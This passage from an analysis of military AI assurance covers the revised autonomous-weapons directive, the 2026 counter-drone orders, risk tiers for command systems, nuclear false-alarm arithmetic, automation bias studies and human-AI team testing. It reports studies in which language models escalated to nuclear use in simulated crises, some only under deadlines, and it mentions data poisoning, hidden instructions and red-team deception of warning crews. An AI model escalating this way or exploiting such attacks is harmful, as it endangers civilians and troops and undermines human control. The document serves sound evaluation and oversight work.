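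Outsiders disagree about what a new version should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the present definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would count software that chooses targets as a weapon in its own right, even when another system fires. That definition would cover some of the decision-support software commanders use.

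Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that a Pentagon memo from January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement. But the requirement is in the 2023 directive, and NSPM-11 ordered an update to that directive in June, which suggests the directive was still in force then. The most important thing to check when the revised directive appears is whether it keeps the requirement.

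Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They cover AI throughout defence, from stock control to weapons, and require each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. This spreads responsibility across the services, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon's most senior officials to review a few weapons. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", so "appropriate" needs interpreting there too. Britain's legal reviews have a firmer basis than American ones because Britain has joined the treaty that requires states to review new weapons. The United States hasn't joined and conducts its reviews under its own policy.

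### What testers should do

In 2023 the US National Academies studied AI testing in the Air Force and found no standard, repeatable process for it. Their report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, recommended putting a senior leader in charge of AI testing and testing systems throughout their life cycles. It also recommended teams that attack the AI as an enemy would, for example by altering what its sensors detect.

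The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives test teams more practical advice. Its starting point is that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because small changes in input can alter the output and the models have too many parameters to explore. Frequent updates also make it harder to generalise from one test to the next.

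The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, while engineers are still choosing the training data. If the counter-drone gun's designers have no images of drones in fog, a tester can point this out before they train the model. Testers should also help to write the requirements. They could replace "The gun must recognise friendly drones", which is too vague to measure, with "The gun must fire on no more than 1 in 1,000 friendly drones". By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take 3,000 independent passes without a mistake, or 150 days at 20 passes a day. The guidebook says a requirement must be testable in practice as well as in principle, so the team would have to simulate most of the passes or accept a weaker claim.

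Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design, can replace some of the trials. Engineers can't prove that a camera will recognise every friendly drone, but they might put a short piece of ordinary code between the AI and the trigger and prove that it never allows the gun to point at the barracks, whatever the AI outputs. The proof covers only the code, so they still have to test that the gun's actual direction matches the direction the code has recorded.

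The guidebook also tells testers to study how people will use the system, including whether operators trust it too much or too little. It mostly leaves generative AI for later editions, which is a large gap now that NSPM-11 calls for using the most advanced commercial models without delay.

These tests produce very different kinds of evidence. Kapusta and colleagues, in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), propose organising it around explicit claims, as in a civil assurance case. For the gun, the main claim might be that it protects the base without unacceptable danger to friendly aircraft. Testers would divide this into smaller claims about detection, identification, the no-fire zone and the crew, then attach evidence to each and keep it up to date. The framework also requires grounds for confidence that the system will achieve its mission, so the developer can't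 satisfy it with a gun that hardly ever fires, whereas a safety case for a driverless taxi can treat a parked car as safe.

The approach should suit programmes with tight schedules, because officials can see which claims still lack evidence and decide whether to go ahead anyway. As with civil assurance cases, it won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to make a claim about.

### The counter-drone orders of 2026

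Urgent fielding is the military counterpart of the FDA's breakthrough pathway, and drone defence is the clearest recent example. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General issued a warning titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The same month, JIATF-401, the task force that coordinates drone defence, gave base commanders more freedom to act, according to the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*.

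On 28 September, Hegseth ordered reviewers to treat any delay to a counter-drone request as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must also create a single process for authorising systems to run on military networks. Authorisation should take days or weeks instead of months, but only for systems that have already passed testing. JIATF-401 will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that each base doesn't have to start from scratch.

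Most of this speeds up review while keeping the evidence the same, which is the least risky way to save time. The shared assessments work like predicates in 510(k) clearance and have the same weakness, which is that the new use may differ from the one already assessed. For example, an assessment from a desert range won't cover falling debris at a base beside a town, so someone still has to check what differs.

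Under a revised version of the order, dated 5 November, officials must record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The revision also drops a sentence about a particular Pentagon lawyer helping to coordinate fielding reviews, and routes completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. The Pentagon didn't explain the change, which may only reflect a reorganisation.

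The instruction to record delays is useful because the harm from waiting is otherwise easy to overlook. But the log will show immediately when a reviewer refuses a good system, while the approval of a dangerous one may not be recorded as a mistake anywhere until the system hurts someone. Reviewers will notice that their superiors are counting only the first kind of mistake. The Pentagon could correct this by having reviewers record the risk of approval in the same log.

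How much a delay costs depends on where the system is going. Suppose drones kill two people a month at a base near the front, and the counter-drone gun would prevent 80% of those deaths. A three-month test then costs

2 × 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 lives

Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the gun has a fault the test would find, and that without the test this fault would make the gun shoot down a helicopter carrying ten people before anyone noticed. Skipping the test would then lose 0.1 × 10, or one life on average, so the commander should field the gun now. At a base at home where drones kill two people once every ten years, waiting for the same test loses only about 0.04 lives on average, so the commander should wait. The expected losses from testing and skipping the test are equal when the gun would save one life every three months.

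This calculation leaves out the possibility that drones over home bases may also be spying. Even so, a rule that treats every delay as a risk needs to specify how large that risk is, or it will push home bases towards the choice that suits the front line.

Normally, the gun would not need a waiver in either place, because Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised systems that defend bases. The main checks left are safety, radio, network and legal reviews, and officials must speed up several of them under the autumn orders. In April, the DoW Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of how the services test, buy and use these systems (*Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026). The findings could show whether officials sped up the reviews by cutting paperwork or by requiring less evidence.

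### Is speed a form of safety?

Supporters of faster fielding argue that a careful review can also lead to deaths, as in the example of the base near the front. They add that if an opponent adopts AI sooner, troops may lose battles they would have won with better equipment, and that precise weapons can spare civilians. NSPM-11 makes both arguments and says that competitors use such systems with little regard for human oversight.

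Since the Cold War, engineers have judged nuclear and other dangerous systems against agreed limits on how likely a deadly failure may be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used claims about an arms race, along with speculative dangers, to justify looser standards for foundation models. In what they call "safety revisionism", familiar safety terms take on vaguer meanings, and models pass evaluations that would not have met the older standards. The public, which bears the risk, has no say in the change. Khlaaf and Myers West also think the change weakens national security, because an army that depends on unreliable or insecure models is easier to defeat.

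The two sides disagree partly about facts. If an opponent's AI weapons really are saving its soldiers and killing yours, more of your soldiers may die while you wait, but haste gains little if the race is mostly a sales argument. Outsiders can't tell which is true because governments keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Even if there is a race, that is weak support for releasing any particular system. The case for the counter-drone gun rests on drones that people can count, while someone who argues for putting a chatbot into a targeting cell "because China will" hasn't identified which deaths it would prevent.

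They also disagree about what should happen when a system can't meet a threshold. Under MIL-STD-882E, a sufficiently senior official can openly accept a high risk. At the base near the front, that official could record a 10% chance of a fatal fault and field the gun anyway. The need for speed can justify that decision, though it doesn't reduce the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is compatible with the decision because the threshold and the risk both stay visible, but it does count against calling the gun safe on the basis of a test that nobody has linked to the chance of killing someone.

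The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns limits on the use of general-purpose AI. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions.

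In civil regulation, the developer declares an intended use and the evidence has to support it. Under "any lawful use" terms, the buyer can choose the use after the sale. A reasonable argument for this is that a company shouldn't decide how a democracy defends itself. But when the buyer chooses the use later, the supplier's tests provide little evidence of whether the model suits a given mission. The military has to produce that evidence itself, with fewer independent testers than it had two years ago.

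Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter from Democratic lawmakers who worry that the department put AI adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. The letter doesn't establish that AI caused any error.

### Monitoring in the field

Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding. A military has some advantages over a hospital in doing this because it owns the weapons, can order crews to report problems and knows where every unit is. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records, and jamming can stop it from transmitting them first. Designers can reduce the loss by keeping a copy of each command and the last clear image at the control station.

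Finding out whether the weapon identified its targets correctly is harder, as it is with missed diagnoses. Suppose a counter-drone gun shoots at 200 objects in a month and soldiers recover 120 of them, all enemy drones. By the rule of three, the share of mistakes among objects like those is probably below 2.5%. The other 80 fell where nobody could safely look and may have included birds or friendly drones. If a weapon attacks people in enemy-held territory, its owners may never learn who they were.

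Incident reports could help crews elsewhere if someone collected them. JIATF-401 seems well placed to do this for drone defence because it already stores technical data and hazard assessments. If a gun at one base nearly fires on a friendly drone, crews at other bases should hear about it that day. Secrecy makes sharing reports between services and allies difficult, but a report can describe the failure without naming the location.

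The directive requires tests after an update to confirm that critical safety features still work, using simulation where feasible. If the update adds a new operating state, such as a mode for tracking several drones at once, that state may need its own tests. If retesting is slow, a wartime enemy may change its drones again before the update is ready. Maintaining a set of simulated attacks that runs overnight would shorten the wait, provided that testers keep adding attacks seen in the field.

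Congress may add requirements. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate panel's rules would require operator supervision, fail-safes and records of the data behind target selection. Bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would sort autonomous weapons and other military AI by the level of human judgement needed to limit the danger to troops and civilians. This would be close to a system of risk tiers. The bill would also require a way for people to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways.

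Switching off a weapon can be dangerous. A hospital without its stroke alert still has radiologists, but a base that shuts down its only counter-drone gun has no protection until a replacement arrives. The military also cannot rely on the supplier to step in, because NSPM-11 says that no company may be able to disable a system that troops depend on or change it without the government's approval. Commanders therefore need a way to turn off part of a system. For example, they could return the gun to the version in which the crew selects every target. It would stop fewer drones in a mass attack, but the base could keep firing while engineers looked for the fault.

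## What do command and control systems need in addition?

Command and control covers the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation, decide and direct forces. Most AI in these systems merges radar tracks, lists possible targets or compares plans, and an officer makes the decision. Because this AI doesn't fire weapons, most of it falls outside Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for autonomous weapons. Solomon, in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, points out that language models can shape targeting and escalation well before anyone uses force.

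Suppose a program searches images of 5,000 vehicles and lists 80 as likely missile launchers. An officer studies the 80 and approves strikes on 10. A person chose every target, but the program had already ruled out 4,920 vehicles that the officer never saw.

Risk tiers for medical software don't fit command and control well either, because they rate one product with one stated purpose. In a headquarters, one program's output is often the next one's input. For example, a sensor program might label a truck as a launcher, a targeting program then adds it to a target list, and a planning program plans an attack on it. If each program is right 95% of the time, as measured in its own test, and the errors are independent, about 14% of the plans will contain at least one mistake.

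In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that a final human veto comes too late, because earlier software choices have already narrowed the options. Requiring approval at every step would remove the speed that makes AI attractive, so they want engineers to build the commander's intent into the software as limits and priorities. They are right about the veto, but the software would still need to be tested to see whether it follows those limits in situations the commander didn't foresee, and they don't explain how to do that.

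### Ranking the functions

One way to tier these systems is by how close the output is to a decision to use force, how long people have to check it, and whether they can undo a mistake. The ranking below is illustrative. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published an official one for these functions.

| Tier | Function | Nearness to force | Time to check | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
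| 1 | Logistics | Distant | Days | Usually |
| 2 | Sensor fusion | Several steps away | Seconds to hours | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| 3 | Target nomination | One step away | Minutes to days | Not after the strike |
| 4 | Course-of-action advice | One step away, for a whole force | Minutes to hours | Partly |
| 5 | Nuclear warning | One step away from a nuclear launch | Minutes | Not after a launch |

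Logistics is the easiest place to start using AI because mistakes are easy to notice. If a program sends the wrong spare parts, the unit finds out when it opens the crates. Congress has encouraged this use. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists a section of the 2026 defence authorisation act on bringing commercial AI into military logistics.

Sensor fusion combines data from radars, satellites and other sources into one picture. Operators can compare this picture with the separate feeds if they have time and the system lets them see those feeds.

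Target nomination is harder to supervise because the list can grow faster than people can check it. Critics raised this danger at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If three analysts each need 20 minutes to confirm a target, they can confirm 72 in an eight-hour shift. A program that nominates 500 in that time leaves them about three minutes per target.

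Course-of-action advice belongs in a higher risk tier than target nomination because it is harder to verify. An analyst can compare a nominated target with a recent photograph, but nobody can look up whether a plan will make an opponent back down. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that AI systems produced thousands of solutions during the Air Force's DASH experiments. A commander can't read thousands of plans, so the software's ranking of them matters as much as their quality.

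Nuclear warning systems belong in the highest risk tier because a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning and could not take back a launched missile. A scale based on autonomy would place them near the bottom, since they only provide information.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, gives a different ranking, also unofficial, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He puts logistics and maintenance at the low-risk end, planning somewhat higher, advice to a president higher still, and AI that decides alone at the top. But he thinks AI would add only modestly to the risk of false alarms, because computers already process much of the warning data.

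Long ranks the risk that AI adds to present arrangements, while the table ranks how bad a mistake could be. The possible harm should determine how much evidence a tester demands. Once that evidence is available, the comparison with the present system should determine whether to switch. Long may be right that AI warning would be no worse than what exists, but a test should establish this.

Long also shows how a reference tool can gradually become an adviser. American presidents have a binder of nuclear options called the Black Book. Its contents could be moved to a tablet, which could then be linked to databases. Later versions could offer information that the president seemed to want but hadn't asked for, and finally recommend an option with pros and cons. Each step looks small, but a risk tier assigned to the first version would be badly wrong for the last.

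The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends "firebreaks" between functions. A unit couldn't use a tool approved for support work to help make decisions without a new review, new tests and new authorisation. For example, a program that tracks fuel deliveries would have to go through these steps before planners used it to predict when an enemy will attack.

### What "human control" leaves open

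In November 2024, US and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a similar commitment in a joint document submitted in 2022. These commitments are political, and inspectors cannot verify them.

US law contains a similar principle. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act makes it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section also mentions validating orders from command authorities, but it sets no test that a system must pass.

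The Biden administration's 2024 framework, which NSPM-11 almost certainly ended, had gone further by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision as well as carrying it out.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today. The draft would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that ban in a separate bill. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong guardrails in the final act.

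All of these texts could permit a troubling sequence in which one AI system reports an attack, another estimates how many missiles will survive if the president waits, and a third presents three options. With two minutes left, the president picks the first option. A human has taken a positive action, but every fact behind it came from software that nobody had time to question.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments or must use AI to keep up. A usable rule would have to specify which information must reach the president without passing through AI, who must confirm it, and how much time the procedure reserves for raising doubts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle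 of human control into operational safeguards.

### What an alarm means

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. (Nobody knows the real figure.)

Over 10 million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms on the quiet days. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

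P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

An alarm therefore means a real attack about 9% of the time. An officer who heard that the detector was "99% accurate" might assume that most alarms are real.

AI could improve these odds. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. If such software halved the false alarms and still caught 99% of attacks, about 17% of alarms would be real, which is a useful gain but still leaves most alarms false.

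A second sensor could help far more. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the first detector, and the two err independently. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. If both sounded, the chance of a real attack would be 99.9%. Requiring both to sound would reduce the share of attacks detected from 99% to 98%.

Nearly all of this gain depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If the radar also gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10 cases where the first detector does, a double alarm is real only about half the time. Two sensors might share a weakness because one company wrote the software for both, or because both programs were trained on the same past launches. Their data might also pass through the same computer before reaching operators. In November 1979, a training exercise ran by mistake on a live computer at NORAD, the North American air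 defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Staff checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. An AI system that merges all the feeds into one score could remove that check unless operators can still reach each sensor directly.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on events outside the sensors. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and the same single alarm would then be real about 91% of the time. Long suggests that AI could add intelligence on an opponent's readiness to the warning data. This could improve the estimate, but it also creates a risk of counting the crisis twice. If the program's 91% already accounts for the crisis and the president adjusts for it again by the same factor, 91% becomes 99.9%. Operators therefore need to see what went into a score as well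 as the score itself.

Agahi writes that AI may be good at detecting a missile launch, but that judging whether the launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context. This distinction also matters for testing, because engineers have plenty of data on launches, from space rockets, missile tests and recent wars, but none on a nuclear missile attack.

### Will people check the output?

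Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, even when there is evidence against it. The best recent experiment on it comes from medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice that had errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so such training doesn't seem to be enough protection.

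Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to targeting in their 2024 paper, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants identified targets in briefly shown images and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot or computer adviser then agreed or disagreed with them at random. In the larger study, of 423 people, participants reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time when the adviser disagreed. The random advice lowered their accuracy from about 70% to about 50%.

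The participants weren't soldiers and had no one to ask for a second opinion, so trained crews might resist bad advice better. Horowitz and Kahn (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-trust it, while those with no experience slightly under-trusted it. The bias levelled off among people who knew more. Experience probably helps, but the Pakistani doctors' results suggest that a short course can leave people knowing just enough to over-trust AI.

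Distrust can be harmful as well. Officers who have seen ten false alarms might dismiss the eleventh even if it is real. People should rely on a system more when it is right than when it is wrong, and a survey asking whether they "trust" it won't measure this.

Agahi cites a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as a warning about AI assessments that nobody has checked against reliable intelligence. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. US forces used AI to help find targets in that war. The case does not show what part AI played in this strike, but it does show why a reviewer has to examine the underlying intelligence, because checking that the program processed its data correctly would not reveal that the data were wrong.

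### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against one another, choosing from actions ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model ever chose to surrender or fully accommodate its opponent.

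GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have judged it safe. Some benchmarks have a similar problem because their scores change with the wording, but deadlines are common in real crises.

Other studies find large differences between models. In 2025, researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked seven models to choose among policy options in 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some, including Qwen2 and a small version of Llama 3.1, recommended escalation more readily than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Solomon cites an older Stanford brief in which every major model tested escalated unpredictably and some recommended nuclear strikes. All the models in that work are now well behind the best current models.

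These games can't show how likely a model is to cause a war. A model playing a leader can act on a bad idea directly, while a model advising a leader would first have to persuade someone. The model may also treat the exercise as fiction and escalate because stories about crises seldom end in quiet compromise. The researcher chooses the opponent, the available actions and the deadline. The simulation has no real casualties and no participants with decades of experience interpreting the other side's signals.

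Comparing models with human players helps with some of this. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US–China crisis scenario to 214 national security experts and to language models. Their choices overlapped considerably but also differed significantly. When the models simulated a discussion among several players, the players agreed far too easily. An officer who used such a model to simulate a group of advisers would hear less disagreement than real advisers would offer. But human war games don't reliably predict real crises, so matching the experts wouldn't prove that a model gives good advice.

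The results are still useful for finding faults. A model that recommends a nuclear strike because of a deadline has a weakness that its developer should know about, even if the crisis was unrealistic. Finding no faults in such games would be much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### Three proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency write a single method for assessing AI in NC3, the warning, decision and transmission systems for nuclear forces. The US system has more than 200 components. The method would cover confident but false output from generative models, people deferring too much to machines, and attacks on the software, such as corrupting the training data or hiding an instruction in a message that the model reads. The Pentagon's AI office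 and Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, would apply the method.

This would cover failures that a rule about human control misses. It would also treat a program that simulates ageing warheads less strictly than one used for early warning, although a leak from the simulation program could be serious. Its main gap is that it sets no limit on acceptable risk, so an office could complete every assessment and still not know when to refuse a system.

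*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes a numerical limit on the risk of accidental nuclear launch. The idea comes from civil nuclear power, where US regulators first prescribed safety equipment and later added numerical goals. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Operators have some freedom in how they meet such a goal. Similarly, nuclear-armed states could agree to keep the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year, whatever technology they use.

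Engineers would estimate the chance with an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI tool invents a serious threat once a year. Other systems correct 99 in 100 of these errors, operators who check the original data catch 99 in 100 of the rest, and leaders reject all but 1 in 1,000 of those that remain. The annual chance of an accidental launch is then

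1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

or 1 in 10 million, right at the limit. If the errors that get past the other systems are also the most convincing ones, operators might catch only 80 in 100. The chance then rises to 1 in 500,000, twenty times the limit. And this is only one possible starting error, while the limit has to cover all of them together.

Engineers can use the tree to see where a better safeguard would help most, but nobody can confirm the total by observation. By the rule of three, direct support for that total would require 30 million years without an accidental launch. Sixty-five years without one show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 22 a year. Saltini and Pan accept that such methods are weak on human behaviour and organisational culture, so they would keep several layers of protection. They also accept that the risk may be impossible to quantify with confidence,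 but think that trying would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

A rival would also find a numerical limit no easier to verify than that promise. Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, looks more practical as a first step. Testers can run the old and new systems on the same cases and see which makes more dangerous mistakes, even if they can't calculate the absolute risk of either.

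Solomon proposes rules for using language models throughout the military. No model could start or approve an attack, choose or rank targets, change the rules of engagement or carry out plans in a crisis on its own. In a crisis or in strategic planning, a lieutenant colonel or higher-ranking officer, or a civilian equivalent, would have to approve each output before it was used. A log would record the prompt, the output and a brief reason for approval. Independent auditors would test the models in crisis simulations and suspend any that escalated too readily.

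The log is the best part of the proposal, because investigators could later see the model's output and why someone accepted it. Requiring an officer to approve every output is weaker. If there were 200 in an eight-hour shift, the officer would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and the drone experiment suggests how such reviews might turn out. Solomon also doesn't specify how much escalation in a simulation would be too much. The oversight committee would sit under the Defense Department, so its members would need protection from the commanders whose systems they suspend.

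### Testing people and machines together

A program that passes its own test can still fail in a control room because people misread it or trust it too much. The experts gathered by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 therefore wanted testers to evaluate the whole human–AI team. The organisation had earlier proposed that operators in these tests be tired, distracted or under pressure, as they might be in a real crisis.

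A useful trial would compare crews working without AI, the AI alone, and crews working with it. Testers would plant errors in some of the AI's outputs. If 20 independent crews each faced three planted false alarms and caught all 60, the rule of three would suggest that crews miss fewer than 1 in 20. But three decisions by one crew aren't fully independent, so the upper limit on the miss rate would be higher. Frequent planted alarms also keep people alert, so a crew that faces three in a week may do much better than one that has waited 27 years for its first. Some planted alarms should therefore arrive during ordinary shifts, in a training system that can't send orders to real forces.

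In a red-team exercise, people play an attacker who knows how the system works. For a warning system, they might imitate a missile's heat signature, tamper with one sensor, or insert a false report that matches what the crew already fears. Testers who examined only the model would miss the last attack, because it targets the crew as much as the software.

Past false alarms provide some of the most realistic test cases:

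| Year | What happened | What a replay could test |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | A training exercise ran on a live NORAD computer | Whether the crew can reach the sensors without using the AI |
| 1980 | A faulty computer chip produced changing counts of incoming missiles | Whether the system recognises that the numbers make no sense |
| 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five missiles | Whether the AI lowers its confidence when the radars see nothing |
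| 1995 | Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack | Whether an advance notice reaches the people who need it |

All four will be in language models' training data, so testers should change the dates, places and other details. They should also include records of real launches, or a developer could pass with a system that labels everything a false alarm.

Near misses can add cases that nobody would have invented. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Arms Control Today. The repository will capture near misses only if crews report events that ended well. If an operator notices an AI error and corrects it in ten seconds, the shift looks like a success, but the next operator may miss the same error. The reports will be more complete if crews aren't punished for them, and more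 useful if they record how long the correction took.

Crews also need a manual procedure for when the AI fails or they stop trusting it, and they must be able to complete it in the time available. If merging the feeds by hand takes 12 minutes and a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in 10, the procedure is too slow. People lose skills they don't use, so crews should regularly work whole shifts without the AI. When the AI saves time, the procedure can reserve that time for checking. One expert at the February meeting noted that slow human channels can help to calm a crisis, a benefit that disappears if all the time saved is used to decide sooner.

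Someone outside the programme should review all of this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct independent, periodic fail-safe reviews, which look for ways that weapons could be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumption that a system will behave largely as designed. It would be better to repeat the review after each major software change than to wait for the next scheduled one.

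### Why early release is hardest to defend here

The case for releasing a medical device on less evidence depends on regulators learning from its use. With an insulin assistant, a regulator can compare thousands of patients, limit how many people use it and withdraw it if the results are bad. None of this works for a nuclear warning system. It may never encounter a real attack, so even decades of use would not show how it responds to one.

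Operating the detector would provide evidence about its false alarm rate, but too slowly. Ten years without a false alarm would support only an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 1,200 days. Supporting the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 days would take 30,000 days, or 82 years, and any update to the detector would raise doubts about whether the earlier results still applied. The system also can't be released to a small group of users first, and the first serious error could be so catastrophic that there is no chance to correct the system afterward.

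Testers can check whether a new AI system is better than the present one without giving it any influence. Defenders of early release could argue that the present system may be worse. Long's view that AI would add little to the existing risk lends some support to this argument, and a country with failing sensors might have good reason to hurry. To compare the two systems, testers can run the new one on decades of stored sensor data that its developers never used for training, and then alongside the old one for several years with its output hidden from the people who advise the president. Thirty years of recordings would provide about 11,000 days, enough to support a bound of roughly 1 in 3,700 per day. If the new system raised fewer false alarms than the old one and recognised as many real launches, ordinary testing would have justified its use.

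Faster release is easier to justify for systems ranked as lower risk. If a logistics program sends a brigade the wrong fuel filters, the mechanics will know within days, and the commander can go back to ordering them by hand.
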